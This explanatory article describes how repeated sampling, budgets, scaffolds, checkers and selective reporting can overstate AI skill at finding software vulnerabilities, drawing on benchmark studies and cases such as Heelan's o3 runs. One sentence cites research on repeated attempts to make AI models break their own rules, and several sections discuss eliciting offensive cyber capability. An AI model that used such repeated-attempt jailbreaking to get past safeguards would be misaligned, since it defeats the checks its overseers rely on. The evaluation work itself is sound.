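# How brute-force sampling and selective reporting overstate AI skill at finding software vulnerabilities

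## What a claim about AI vulnerability finding says

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to crash a server or read private files. People have looked for such flaws for decades by reading code and by running fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Since 2024, they have also used systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. That year, Google reported that its Big Sleep agent had found previously unknown flaws in real software, and in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones.

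The public usually hears about AI skill at finding vulnerabilities through one striking bug found in well-known software or a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Either report can be accurate and still lead readers to overestimate the system, partly because organisations measure different things. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey drawing on more than 50,000 sources that has not yet been peer reviewed, found that the claims are rarely comparable. The tasks range from flagging suspicious code to delivering an accepted fix, the share of the work done by humans varies, and many of the reports come from the organisations that built the systems.

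### Vulnerabilities, proofs of concept and exploits

*Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. A login page that accepts any password meets this definition, but many bugs, such as a misaligned button, do not.

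A proof of concept is a demonstration of the flaw, such as an input file that makes the program crash. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit broadly, as any software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if it only demonstrates that the flaw exists. Most people who talk about AI systems writing exploits mean a working attack. This narrower sense is the useful one because turning a flaw into an attack can be very hard. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor, the kind of program that isolates cloud customers from one another, but could not turn into a functioning exploit. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working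 exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

A press release can use "finding" for two tasks that Lbath and colleagues separate, discovery and validation. They count a system as discovering a vulnerability only if nobody pointed it to a candidate and the flaw proves real. In validation, someone else supplies the candidate, and the system confirms or rejects it and produces the proof if it is real. A system may do well at validation and poorly at discovery.

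### How an agent searches

A language model alone only produces text. To look for a flaw it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and checking steps. Model and scaffold together make an agent. (Some sources say "harness" for scaffold.)

Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They start an isolated container holding the target program and its source code, then give the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code if that helps. It repeats this process, then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the flaw. Each execution from a fresh start is a run, or attempt.

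The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a bug. Many runs then start in parallel, beginning with the highest-rated files, and each run targets a different file so that the agents do not all find the same bug. A final agent judges whether each report is real and interesting. The checker is whatever decides that an attempt succeeded. Here it has three layers: a tool that detects memory errors when the program runs, the final agent, and human experts who review the most severe reports before anyone contacts the software's maintainers. A false positive is a report of a nonexistent flaw that the checker accepts.

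### Existence claims, rates and generalisations

A sentence such as "the AI finds vulnerabilities" can mean three different things. It can be an existence claim (the system found a particular bug), a rate (it succeeds on some percentage of tasks), or a generalisation (it will do as well on software nobody has tried it on).

Suppose a company uses its AI agent to look for flaws in 50 open-source libraries that decode images. It gives each library 20 runs at $10 a run, for a total of 1,000 runs and $10,000. In 15 of the libraries, at least one run finds a real flaw. One of those flaws is twelve years old, and the maintainer confirms and fixes it. The company then announces that its agent found a twelve-year-old flaw, that for $10 the agent finds a flaw in 30% of image libraries, and that customers can expect the same on their own code.

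The existence claim is true, whatever happened in the other 999 runs. The rate is false. Only 25 of the 1,000 runs succeeded, so a single $10 run on each of the 50 libraries would, on average, find flaws in only one or two of them. Reaching 30% took 20 runs per library, which cost $200. The generalisation is also false. The engineers had spent a month adjusting the prompts until the agent did well on those 50 libraries, and when they try 50 others, with the same 20 runs each, it finds flaws in only three, or 6%.

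The report of the bug in the example is true, and a reader who hears about the bug first will tend to believe the rest. Similarly, in the real Firefox result, Opus 4.6 did produce a working browser exploit, so the claim that it can is true, but its success rate was below 1%.

Statisticians at NIST, the US standards institute, call the other two claims benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *New Report* (February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. Many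 security benchmarks consist of puzzles, or of flaws that the organisers reproduced or planted, and Lbath and colleagues argue that scores on them do not establish what a system has achieved on real software.

A reported rate may be precision, the share of a system's reports that are real, or recall, the share of existing flaws that it finds. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision because nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed in real code. They report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings that the firms assessed. That is strong evidence that the assessed reports were sound, but it doesn't measure how many runs found nothing.

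*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) instead measures what share of known flaws an agent catches, using 40 code changes that had introduced flaws at a single organisation. Each case moves the score by 2.5 percentage points. The paper leaves precision to other evaluations and does not test how well the results generalise. It reports a modest rate and states its limits, so a reader can take the result at face value.

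### The parts of a complete claim

Readers can't interpret a percentage or a cost per bug without knowing what produced it. Six pieces of information are enough to make the meaning clear. The best-known result in Carlini and colleagues' account, a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines running the OpenBSD operating system, provides an example of each.

| Part | What it covers | The OpenBSD result |
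|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact model and version | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, retries, checking steps | Anthropic's Claude Code in an isolated container, a one-paragraph prompt, a different file for each agent |
| Budget | All the runs, tokens, time or money allowed | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| Targets | Which software or tasks, and how the testers picked them | OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security |
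| Checker | What decides that an attempt succeeded | Reproduction on the running program, a second agent's review, human experts for the severest reports |
| Selection rule | Which results the testers chose to publish | The most critical OpenBSD finding; the same runs produced several dozen others |

The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. The better measure of cost is the $20,000 for the whole search, spread over everything it found. They also disclose that they could describe in detail only a small fraction of the flaws they had found, because more than 99% were still unpatched.

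*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which agents handle real vulnerabilities from start to finish, shows how much the budget matters. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 11.0% with a limit of $5 and 19.2% with a limit of $10. Because the model costs more per token (a small chunk of text that models read or write), it trailed at low budgets, but it could achieve the best results at generous ones. Its rank depended on the budget, so a claim that gives the rank without the dollar limit is incomplete.

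Scaffolds need the same disclosure. A configuration is one particular combination of model, scaffold, prompt and settings, and changing any part of it can change the score. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat a publicly available model inside a private scaffold as a private system, since outsiders cannot use the configuration that was tested. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which concerns a different field, says researchers should report scaffold details with the same rigour as model details. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

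### Underelicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the ability it has. Giving every model one run and a plain prompt would lead to underelicitation, which means measuring less ability than the model has because the test gave it too little help or too few attempts. Governments and developers test models for hacking ability largely to learn what an attacker could do with them, and a determined attacker will not stop after one attempt.

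The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual elicitation techniques, including better prompts, access to a command line, an agent scaffold, and generating several candidate answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Choosing the best of many answers can also inflate a score. It reflects a real ability if the procedure can recognise its own good answer on a new target, but a researcher who looks at the answer key and keeps the run that matched has learned little about what the system would do alone.

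The gains from elicitation can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks. In *ReCreate* (2026), a single model solved 184 software issues at least once across five human-designed scaffolds. It solved 147 of them with the best scaffold, and only 52 under every scaffold. An evaluator who tried only one scaffold would have blamed the model for failures partly caused by the scaffold. Both results come from general software repair, so the size of the effect may differ in vulnerability research.

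Raising the token limit does not always help, though. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on security puzzles for a group of government AI institutes, varying the temperature (the randomness of the output), the token limit, the prompt and the tools one at a time. Both models' success rates levelled off before one million tokens, and raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million barely improved the more verbose model's rate. Repeating the attempts mattered more. Over ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 puzzles in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 39, so the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on luck for roughly half the puzzles.

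Evaluators distinguish pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Pass@k is more relevant to what a patient attacker could achieve, while a developer who plans to run the agent once on each code change needs pass@1. Official guidance accepts that elicitation can err in either direction, by underestimating a model or by overfitting to the test tasks, which produces gains that do not carry over to new ones.

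### What counts as overstatement

If large budgets and heavy scaffolds are sometimes the right way to test, using them does not by itself make a claim overstated. A workable definition is that a claim overstates an AI system's ability when it asserts a skill that a fresh test, with the same frozen procedure and stated budget, would not reproduce.

"Frozen" means that the testers fix the model, scaffold, prompts and rule for choosing results before the fresh test starts and don't change them afterward. The "stated budget" is the one in the claim, even if the testers actually used a different amount. "Fresh" means new runs, and also new targets if the claim covers more than the original ones. The second result doesn't have to match the first exactly, because success rates vary from one set of runs to the next, but the difference should be within that normal variation.

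If the company had claimed that 20 runs and $200 per image library find flaws in 30% of those 50 libraries, the claim would stand under this definition, even though the method is brute force, because a repeat should give about the same figure. If it had stated a budget of $10 per library, a repeat would give 2.5%. On new libraries, even the full $200 each finds flaws in only 6%. The definition doesn't apply to the discovery of the twelve-year-old bug, which did happen, but a fresh test can examine the skill that people infer from it.

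A team that tries many configurations and publishes only the result of the luckiest one overstates the AI's skill, whether it does so knowingly or in good faith.

If the original checker accepted false positives, a second test with the same checker would accept them again and return the same score, even if the AI couldn't find real vulnerabilities. The new test therefore has to establish that the reported flaws exist, using a more reliable method than the original checker if necessary.

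## How repeated attempts raise a success rate

### The formula

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run, so that it fails 98% of the time. If the runs do not influence one another, two runs both fail with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98, about 96%, and a hundred runs all fail with a probability of 0.98^100, about 13%. The remaining 87% is the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds. For any chance p per run, the same steps give:

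pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The agent is no more skilful on its hundredth run than on its first. Each run adds less to the chance of at least one success than the run before it (2 percentage points for the first, about 0.3 for the hundredth), so the agent needs 35 runs to pass 50% and 149 to pass 95%. Repetition doesn't make a success cheaper either. At $10 a run, someone who keeps going until the first success spends $500 on average, regardless of the pass@k they report.

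A large k also narrows the gap between systems of very different skill. An agent with a 20% chance of success per run is ten times as likely as the 2% agent to succeed on the first try. After a hundred runs, the 20% agent is almost certain to have succeeded at least once, and the 2% agent has an 87% chance of having done so.

The formula assumes that runs are independent and that p is the same for each. Agents that pass notes to one another violate the first assumption. A search that sends each agent to a different file, as Anthropic's roughly one thousand OpenBSD runs did, violates the second, because a run that starts in the flawed file has a much better chance than one that starts elsewhere. Each run then has its own p, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on. The formula fits the security researcher Sean Heelan's experiment much better, because he gave a model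 the same code 100 times.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded runs

Testers do not know p, so the obvious shortcut is to put c/n into the formula, where c is the number of successes in n recorded runs. One success in ten runs gives p = 10% and pass@5 = 41%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@5. Suppose the true p is 10%, and small samples give an estimate of 0% half the time and 20% the other half. These estimates average 10%, but the resulting pass@5 figures of 0% and 67% average 34%, below the true 41%.

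The standard estimator avoids the problem by working only with groups of runs that actually took place. It looks at every possible group of k runs among the n and asks what share of the groups contains at least one success. A group without any success consists entirely of the n − c failures, so:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten runs and one success, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 126 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. This is because each group of k independent runs gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, and the average of unbiased estimates is also unbiased.

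The formula for estimating pass@k works only when k is no larger than n, the number of runs. Ten runs contain no group of eleven, for example, so the fraction becomes 0/0. No other formula can give an unbiased estimate for every value of p, the success rate of a single run, because pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in p, while the long-run average of any estimate computed from n runs is a polynomial of degree at most n. A pass@100 figure based on ten runs therefore depends on an assumption about p that cannot be derived from those runs.

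Even when k is less than n, the pass@k estimate can be high for puzzles that the model rarely solves. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from the security company Alias Robotics, reports that OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-5 series scores security puzzles as pass@12 over 16 runs. Under the standard estimator, a puzzle solved in one of the 16 runs would score 75%, and a puzzle solved in two would score 95%, although the success rates per run are 6% and 13%.

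### Why an average cannot go into the formula

Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula can overstate pass@k, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent has a 10% chance per run on each of ten tasks, its pass@20 is 88%. If it instead has a 20% chance on five tasks and can never solve the other five, its average is still 10%, but its pass@20 is 49%. After 20 runs it has almost certainly solved each of the five possible tasks, and more runs cannot raise the score above 50%.

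Applying the formula to an average success rate gives an upper limit, which the true figure reaches only if every task is equally hard. When difficulty varies, extra runs are largely wasted on tasks the agent would have solved anyway, and they do little for tasks where its chance is close to zero.

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained open models to solve security puzzles and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs solves a puzzle, for k from 1 to 5. On a set of university-level puzzles, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 7.7% at pass@1 and 9.6% at pass@2. If the model had the same 7.7% chance of solving every puzzle, pass@2 would have been 14.8%. The measured scores imply that two runs would both solve the same puzzle 2 × 7.7 − 9.6 = 5.8% of the time, so if one run solved a puzzle, another would solve it about three times in four. The gains shrank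 further as k approached 5. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the first few samples already capture most of the model's useful lines of reasoning.

The gap between predicted and measured success is much larger in general software repair. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled many candidate solutions per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open coding model solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. With p = 15.9%, the formula predicts virtually 100% after 250 samples.

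### Power laws and the trouble with extrapolating them

Brown and colleagues found that coverage kept growing while they increased the number of samples over four orders of magnitude. The growth often followed an exponentiated power law:

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

The constants a and b depend on the model and the tasks. The negative logarithm of coverage shrinks by the same factor every time k grows tenfold. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Hughes and colleagues independently found the same relationship in repeated attempts to get AI models to break their own rules.

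The share of unsolved tasks can fall as a power law even though the chance of failing a single task k times, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Here p is the task's chance of success on each attempt. The slower decline can occur because tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks are solved early, so more and more of the remaining tasks have a tiny p. If p ranged evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, the share still unsolved after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If p were exactly 50% for every task, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine attempts.

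*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) also derives a power-law decay, but from a statistical model based on memorisation. Its predictions agreed with coverage curves measured in a simple generative model, a controlled setting very different from an agent reading real code.

The curve of this form that passes through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a of about 1.84 and b of about 0.21, and it predicts 70% coverage at 2,500 samples. It also predicts that coverage will approach 100% as k grows, because a × k^(−b) shrinks toward zero. But if the model can't solve 40% of the issues with any number of samples, coverage can't exceed 60%, and the prediction for 2,500 samples is wrong. The two figures can't show whether such a limit exists, because a curve with two adjustable constants can pass through any two points of this kind.

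Extrapolating from a handful of runs on a single task is even riskier. An agent with a 2% chance of success per run will fail ten runs in a row 82% of the time, which gives it the same record as an agent that can never solve the task. Yet its chance of at least one success in 100 runs (pass@100) is 87%, while the other agent's is 0%. Even with one success in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate per run is about 0.25% to 45%, so pass@100 could be anywhere from 22% to nearly 100%.

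### What larger budgets bought in cyber tests

The runs described so far have a fixed size. Testers can also let each run go on for longer, and several 2026 studies measured how much this helps on security tasks.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of professional capture-the-flag challenges in which an agent proves success by submitting a hidden string. Each model got three runs per puzzle, and most models could spend up to $2.10 per run. The researchers then rescored the finished runs, counting a run as a success only if the agent had solved the puzzle before spending $0.80. The agents did not know their budgets, so a real $0.80 limit should not have changed what they did before reaching it. Comparing each run with its own shortened version also removes the random variation between separate sets of runs.

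| Model | Solved within $0.80 per run | Solved with the full budget | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |

GPT-5.5 gained little from the full budget because it solved most of its puzzles cheaply. Opus 4.8 trailed DeepSeek v4 Flash by 20 points under the lower cap and by 12 with the full budget, so the size of the gap depended on which cap the testers chose. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, shows no gain, but its original cap was $0.75, so there was no extra spending to cut off.

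Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its runs and scored 0%, which reflects the provider's policy and would stay the same over any number of similar runs. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and scored 9.4%, then scored 87.2% in later runs, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two dates. A per-run success rate near zero can thus have causes unrelated to skill, and repeating the runs will not show which cause is responsible.

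McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at much larger budgets. They used UK AI Security Institute data for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, five runs per puzzle and a cap of 50 million tokens per run. The agents learned whether they had solved a puzzle but got no hints about partial progress. Success rates for all ten models were still rising as the token budget reached the cap.

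The definition of "still rising" is lenient, however. It requires growth of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. Each model had 355 runs, so two runs that succeeded only in the second half of the token allowance would be enough to meet it. The finding is good evidence that these models had not reached their limit at 50 million tokens, but much weaker evidence of how steeply their success rates were rising.

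In this data, the formula's p was higher for newer models, so their gains did not come merely from using more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a puzzle as within a model's reach only if at least two of the model's five runs solved it, which excluded single lucky runs. Newer models had greater reach, especially on the harder puzzles. They also solved the puzzles within their reach more consistently and with fewer output tokens.

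Seah and colleagues found that a larger token budget barely helped the more verbose of the two open models they tested. That model reached the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, which could suggest that it needed more tokens. Because raising the limit made so little difference, they concluded that the model was searching inefficiently. The other model usually gave up well before the limit, reaching it in only 19% of its Cybench failures. Both models solved only around a tenth of their Cybench runs.

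### Where the curves flatten

Those two open models levelled off before one million tokens, while the ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million. The point where scores level off evidently depends on the model as well as the task. A flat curve can mean that a model is stuck or that it already does well. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps and a cap of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still gaining at the cap. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score, apparently because it could get no further, and Claude Mythos Preview at a high but not full score.

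Outside offensive security, some scores level off early as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, from 16 million tokens to 30 million and gained 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by contrast, going from one million tokens to ten million added nearly 12 points. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash on investigating security logs, a defensive task, its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within chance.

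A tester with a fixed total budget must choose between one long run and many short ones. Each short run is less likely to succeed, so doing more of them may not help. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs of a tenth the length on five benchmarks, none of them in cybersecurity. Ten short runs raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, but only from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line. On TerminalBench, the short runs overtook the long one only once the total budget reached somewhere between five and ten million tokens.

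The advantage of splitting was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Nobody has published the same comparison for the cyber puzzles. TerminalBench resembles them most, since both require long sequences of commands, and its results suggest that restarts help a little once each run is long enough to make progress.

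A single run can include many attempts. In the main experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, an agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, these resubmissions added 9.3 points when the agent got no feedback and 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three submissions per run. A pass@1 figure from either study therefore measures success in one run, which may include several guesses, so the same model will score lower on a benchmark that allows only one guess.

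### Fuzzing as a baseline

A fuzzer can find flaws through repetition, without any skill at reading code. If only one random input in a billion triggers a flaw, a fuzzer that tries 5,000 inputs a second makes about three billion attempts in a week, and the formula gives it a 95% chance of hitting the flaw.

Fuzzing needs ever more computation to find new flaws. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that finding the same flaws in half the time takes twice as many machines, but finding additional flaws in the same time takes exponentially more. As a simplified example, suppose a random input triggers one flaw once in a million tries, another once in ten million, another once in a hundred million, and so on. Each new flaw then takes about ten times as many tries as the last. The power laws arise for the same reason, since in both cases the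 easy targets go first and the remaining ones have ever smaller chances.

An AI agent that keeps rerunning on one program may face the same rising costs. But it could have a high p on flaws where a fuzzer's p is negligible, such as a flaw that requires an input to satisfy several unusual conditions at once. The agent's success rate alone is not enough to establish this advantage. Testing for it requires giving a fuzzer the same budget on the same targets.

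In the earlier example of the 50 image libraries, the AI agent cost $200 per library and found flaws in 15. At five cents per processor-core hour, $200 pays for 4,000 core-hours of fuzzing, or more than five months on one core. If the fuzzer found flaws in 14 of the same 15 libraries, the agent would have added very little, but if it found flaws in only two, the agent would have done something brute force could not do at that price. The comparison must be in money or machine time, because an agent's run and a fuzzer's input are very different kinds of attempt.

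The testers should also compare which flaws each tool finds, since two tools that each find 15 may find different ones. The target's history matters too, because developers have fuzzed much well-known software for years and the flaws that remain are mostly ones that fuzzers miss. Finding those flaws is stronger evidence of an agent's understanding than finding flaws in code that nobody has fuzzed.

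The 2026 budget studies compare language models only with one another. They show how scores change with budget, but not how much of the score a simpler tool could have reached. A fuzzer would be the wrong tool for many of their puzzles, such as those in cryptography, and the natural baseline would be an older model or a conventional solver.

### Attackers can also repeat their attempts

A high pass@k reflects a real ability of the model and the budget together, even when it comes from brute force. An attacker with a copy of the target software can run an agent a hundred times in private and use whichever run works. Defenders should therefore plan for the 87% chance that at least one run succeeds, rather than the 2% chance that any single run does.

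An attacker working on a private copy of the software can keep trying until the money runs out, but one probing a live service risks detection with every failed attempt. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at both high and low budgets matter, since high budgets show what well-funded groups could do and low budgets show what is available to everyone else.

The claim becomes an overstatement when someone presents a pass@k as a pass@1 or compares it with another system's pass@1. The abstract of the paper by Brown and colleagues comes close to the second case when it says that the open model's 56% with 250 samples outperforms the 43% of the best system that used a single sample. It gives both sample counts, so a careful reader can see the difference. A news item that left them out would make a model with a 15.9% single-sample success rate appear better than one with 43%.

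Mayoral-Vilches objects to such comparisons in cybersecurity, arguing that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". He proposes giving every model the same small budget of one attempt per subtask, at most five steps, and no extended reasoning. Under those rules, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of the 171 subtasks that make up Cybench's puzzles, and his company's largest model solved 56.1%.

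The rules are public and nearly the same for every model, but five steps is a very small budget. When Kassianik and colleagues allowed up to $2.10 per run, the older Opus 4.8 solved 74.4% of whole puzzles. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a tiny budget can make a strong model look weak, and that a company that chooses the budget can influence which model scores higher.

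McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets, compare models over the same wide range, and state the rules on submissions and feedback. For the agent that succeeds 2% of the time, such a report would give both success rates, 2% for $10 and 87% for $1,000.

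## Why the checker decides whether many attempts count as skill

An 87% chance that at least one of a hundred runs succeeds is useful only if a person or program can identify the successful run. If each run produces an input file meant to crash the program, a script can test all hundred files and keep the one that works, so the failed runs cost only $10 each. If each run produces a written argument that some function is unsafe, and the failed arguments are worded as confidently as the good one, a person has to read up to a hundred reports.

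This work is easy to overlook in a benchmark, because the organisers use the answer key to pick out any run that succeeded. A stricter test would make the system submit a single answer, chosen with whatever checks it has. With a reliable crash check, the system would score as high as its pass@100. If it had no check and two of its hundred answers were right, a random choice would be right 2% of the time, no better than a single run.

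An attacker can reliably check an exploit by running it on a private copy of the software, and Anthropic's Firefox exploit test imitated this check. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, counted an exploit as successful only if it read and wrote a local file on the target machine, as an attacker would. The two working exploits cost about $4,000 in total. The failed runs don't cast doubt on them because both passed the check, but the test machine lacked some of the browser's normal defences, including the sandbox that contains such attacks.

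### Crashes and logic flaws

Many serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs are memory-safety bugs, in which the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program during compilation, stops the program and prints a report when this happens. An agent that claims such a bug can therefore prove it by supplying an input that triggers a report.

Carlini and colleagues say that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from imagined ones. They report that Anthropic sent Mozilla, Firefox's developer, 112 bugs in the browser after testing Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. They had also found no false positives in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, after several hundred Mythos Preview runs costing about $10,000.

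The Firefox reports show how much human labour a crash check can save. Three Anthropic researchers validated the first bug by hand, and by the time they had submitted it, the model had produced fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla then encouraged them to send all the crashes in bulk without validating each one. Ben Asher and colleagues say the search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files.

However, a real bug is not necessarily a vulnerability. Ben Asher and colleagues count 22 vulnerabilities among the 112 reports, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla likewise said it had fixed more than 100 bugs, including 22 security flaws. Precision was therefore 100% for bugs and about 20% for vulnerabilities. AddressSanitizer can show that a program misused its memory, but a person still has to judge whether an attacker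 could benefit.

A checker sorts the results after the runs, but it also raises each run's chance of success, because an agent that learns its input did not crash the program can revise its theory and try again. Ben Asher and colleagues use the term "task verifier" for a trusted tool that tells the agent whether its output achieves the goal, and they say such tools helped the model find the Firefox flaws.

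Logic bugs produce no such signal. If a login page lets in a user without a password, the program runs normally, and only someone who knows what the page is for can see the error. Carlini and colleagues say this is why fuzzers struggle with logic bugs, and that they lose their own near-perfect validation when Mythos Preview reports one. They still credit the model with finding many, including several that let a stranger become an administrator.

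Testers can sometimes build a check for a logic bug, for example by setting up two accounts and requiring the agent to read one user's data from the other's account. This works only for rules they thought to write down beforehand. AddressSanitizer needs no such preparation, because reading memory the program has already released is a bug in any program.

### Heelan's hundred runs

In May 2025, Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* described an experiment with no automatic checker. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Heelan had found a flaw by hand while reviewing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He used that flaw to test o3, then a new reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had no scaffold or tools, so it could only read code and write a reply.

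The flaw was a use-after-free, meaning the program keeps using memory after releasing it. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, which covered one command and the functions it calls. His prompt asked for use-after-free flaws, explained what the software does, and urged the model to report nothing rather than a false positive. He then ran the same request 100 times.

The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counts the other 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102. He doesn't explain the difference, but a few runs may have produced more than one report. Of the 36 reports of a bug, 8 were right, a precision of about 22%.

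At an 8% success rate per run, 36 runs would give a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. They would also produce about ten false reports, which an expert could read in a reasonable time. Heelan could recognise a correct report immediately because he already knew the answer, but a reviewer who didn't would have to investigate each one.

Heelan repeated the test with about 12,000 lines of code, enough to include all the command handlers. The model now found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. While reading the other reports, he noticed a similar flaw he had not known about in the code that logs users off. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-37899. Spotting it requires working out how two simultaneous connections can share the same data.

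The discovery was real, but Heelan had to check the reports himself. He estimated that there was about 1 true report for every 50 false ones. At that ratio, a 95% chance of finding the known flaw would take about 300 runs and leave roughly 150 false reports to read. After the second test, he also noticed that some of o3's reports from the first test had pointed out a weakness in his proposed fix for the bug he had found himself. He doubted he would have read every report carefully enough to spot this, given how many were wrong.

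Heelan also ran the smaller test on two older models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. He describes o3 as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the counts are small. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as o3's 8 to Sonnet 3.7's 3 about one time in five.

He also acknowledged that he had not tested whether his prompt helped, and he compared writing it to saying a prayer. He had deleted the code file after the experiment and had to recreate it for publication, so others might not get identical results. When a reader objected to the idea that models reason, he suggested sampling from them as one would from a fuzzer. He wrote that if there is a way to verify results, it doesn't matter if 99% of the output is nonsense.

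Several generations of models have appeared since then, and they do better on comparable tasks. *Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, describes running 2026 models eight times each on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Given the whole file, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the correct function in seven of eight runs, though only after correcting a wrong first answer. GPT-5.4 identified it in two runs, and the best open model in one. The flaw and the code differ from Heelan's, so these rates don't measure progress exactly, but they show that a 2026 model could still miss most of the time.

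Agents can now also run the code they read, which o3 couldn't do in Heelan's test, so they can discard many wrong theories before a person sees them. Mozilla said it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. That is more than ten times as many as in its work with the earlier model, but the comparison doesn't adjust for how much searching each model did.

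### Rare bugs and false alarms

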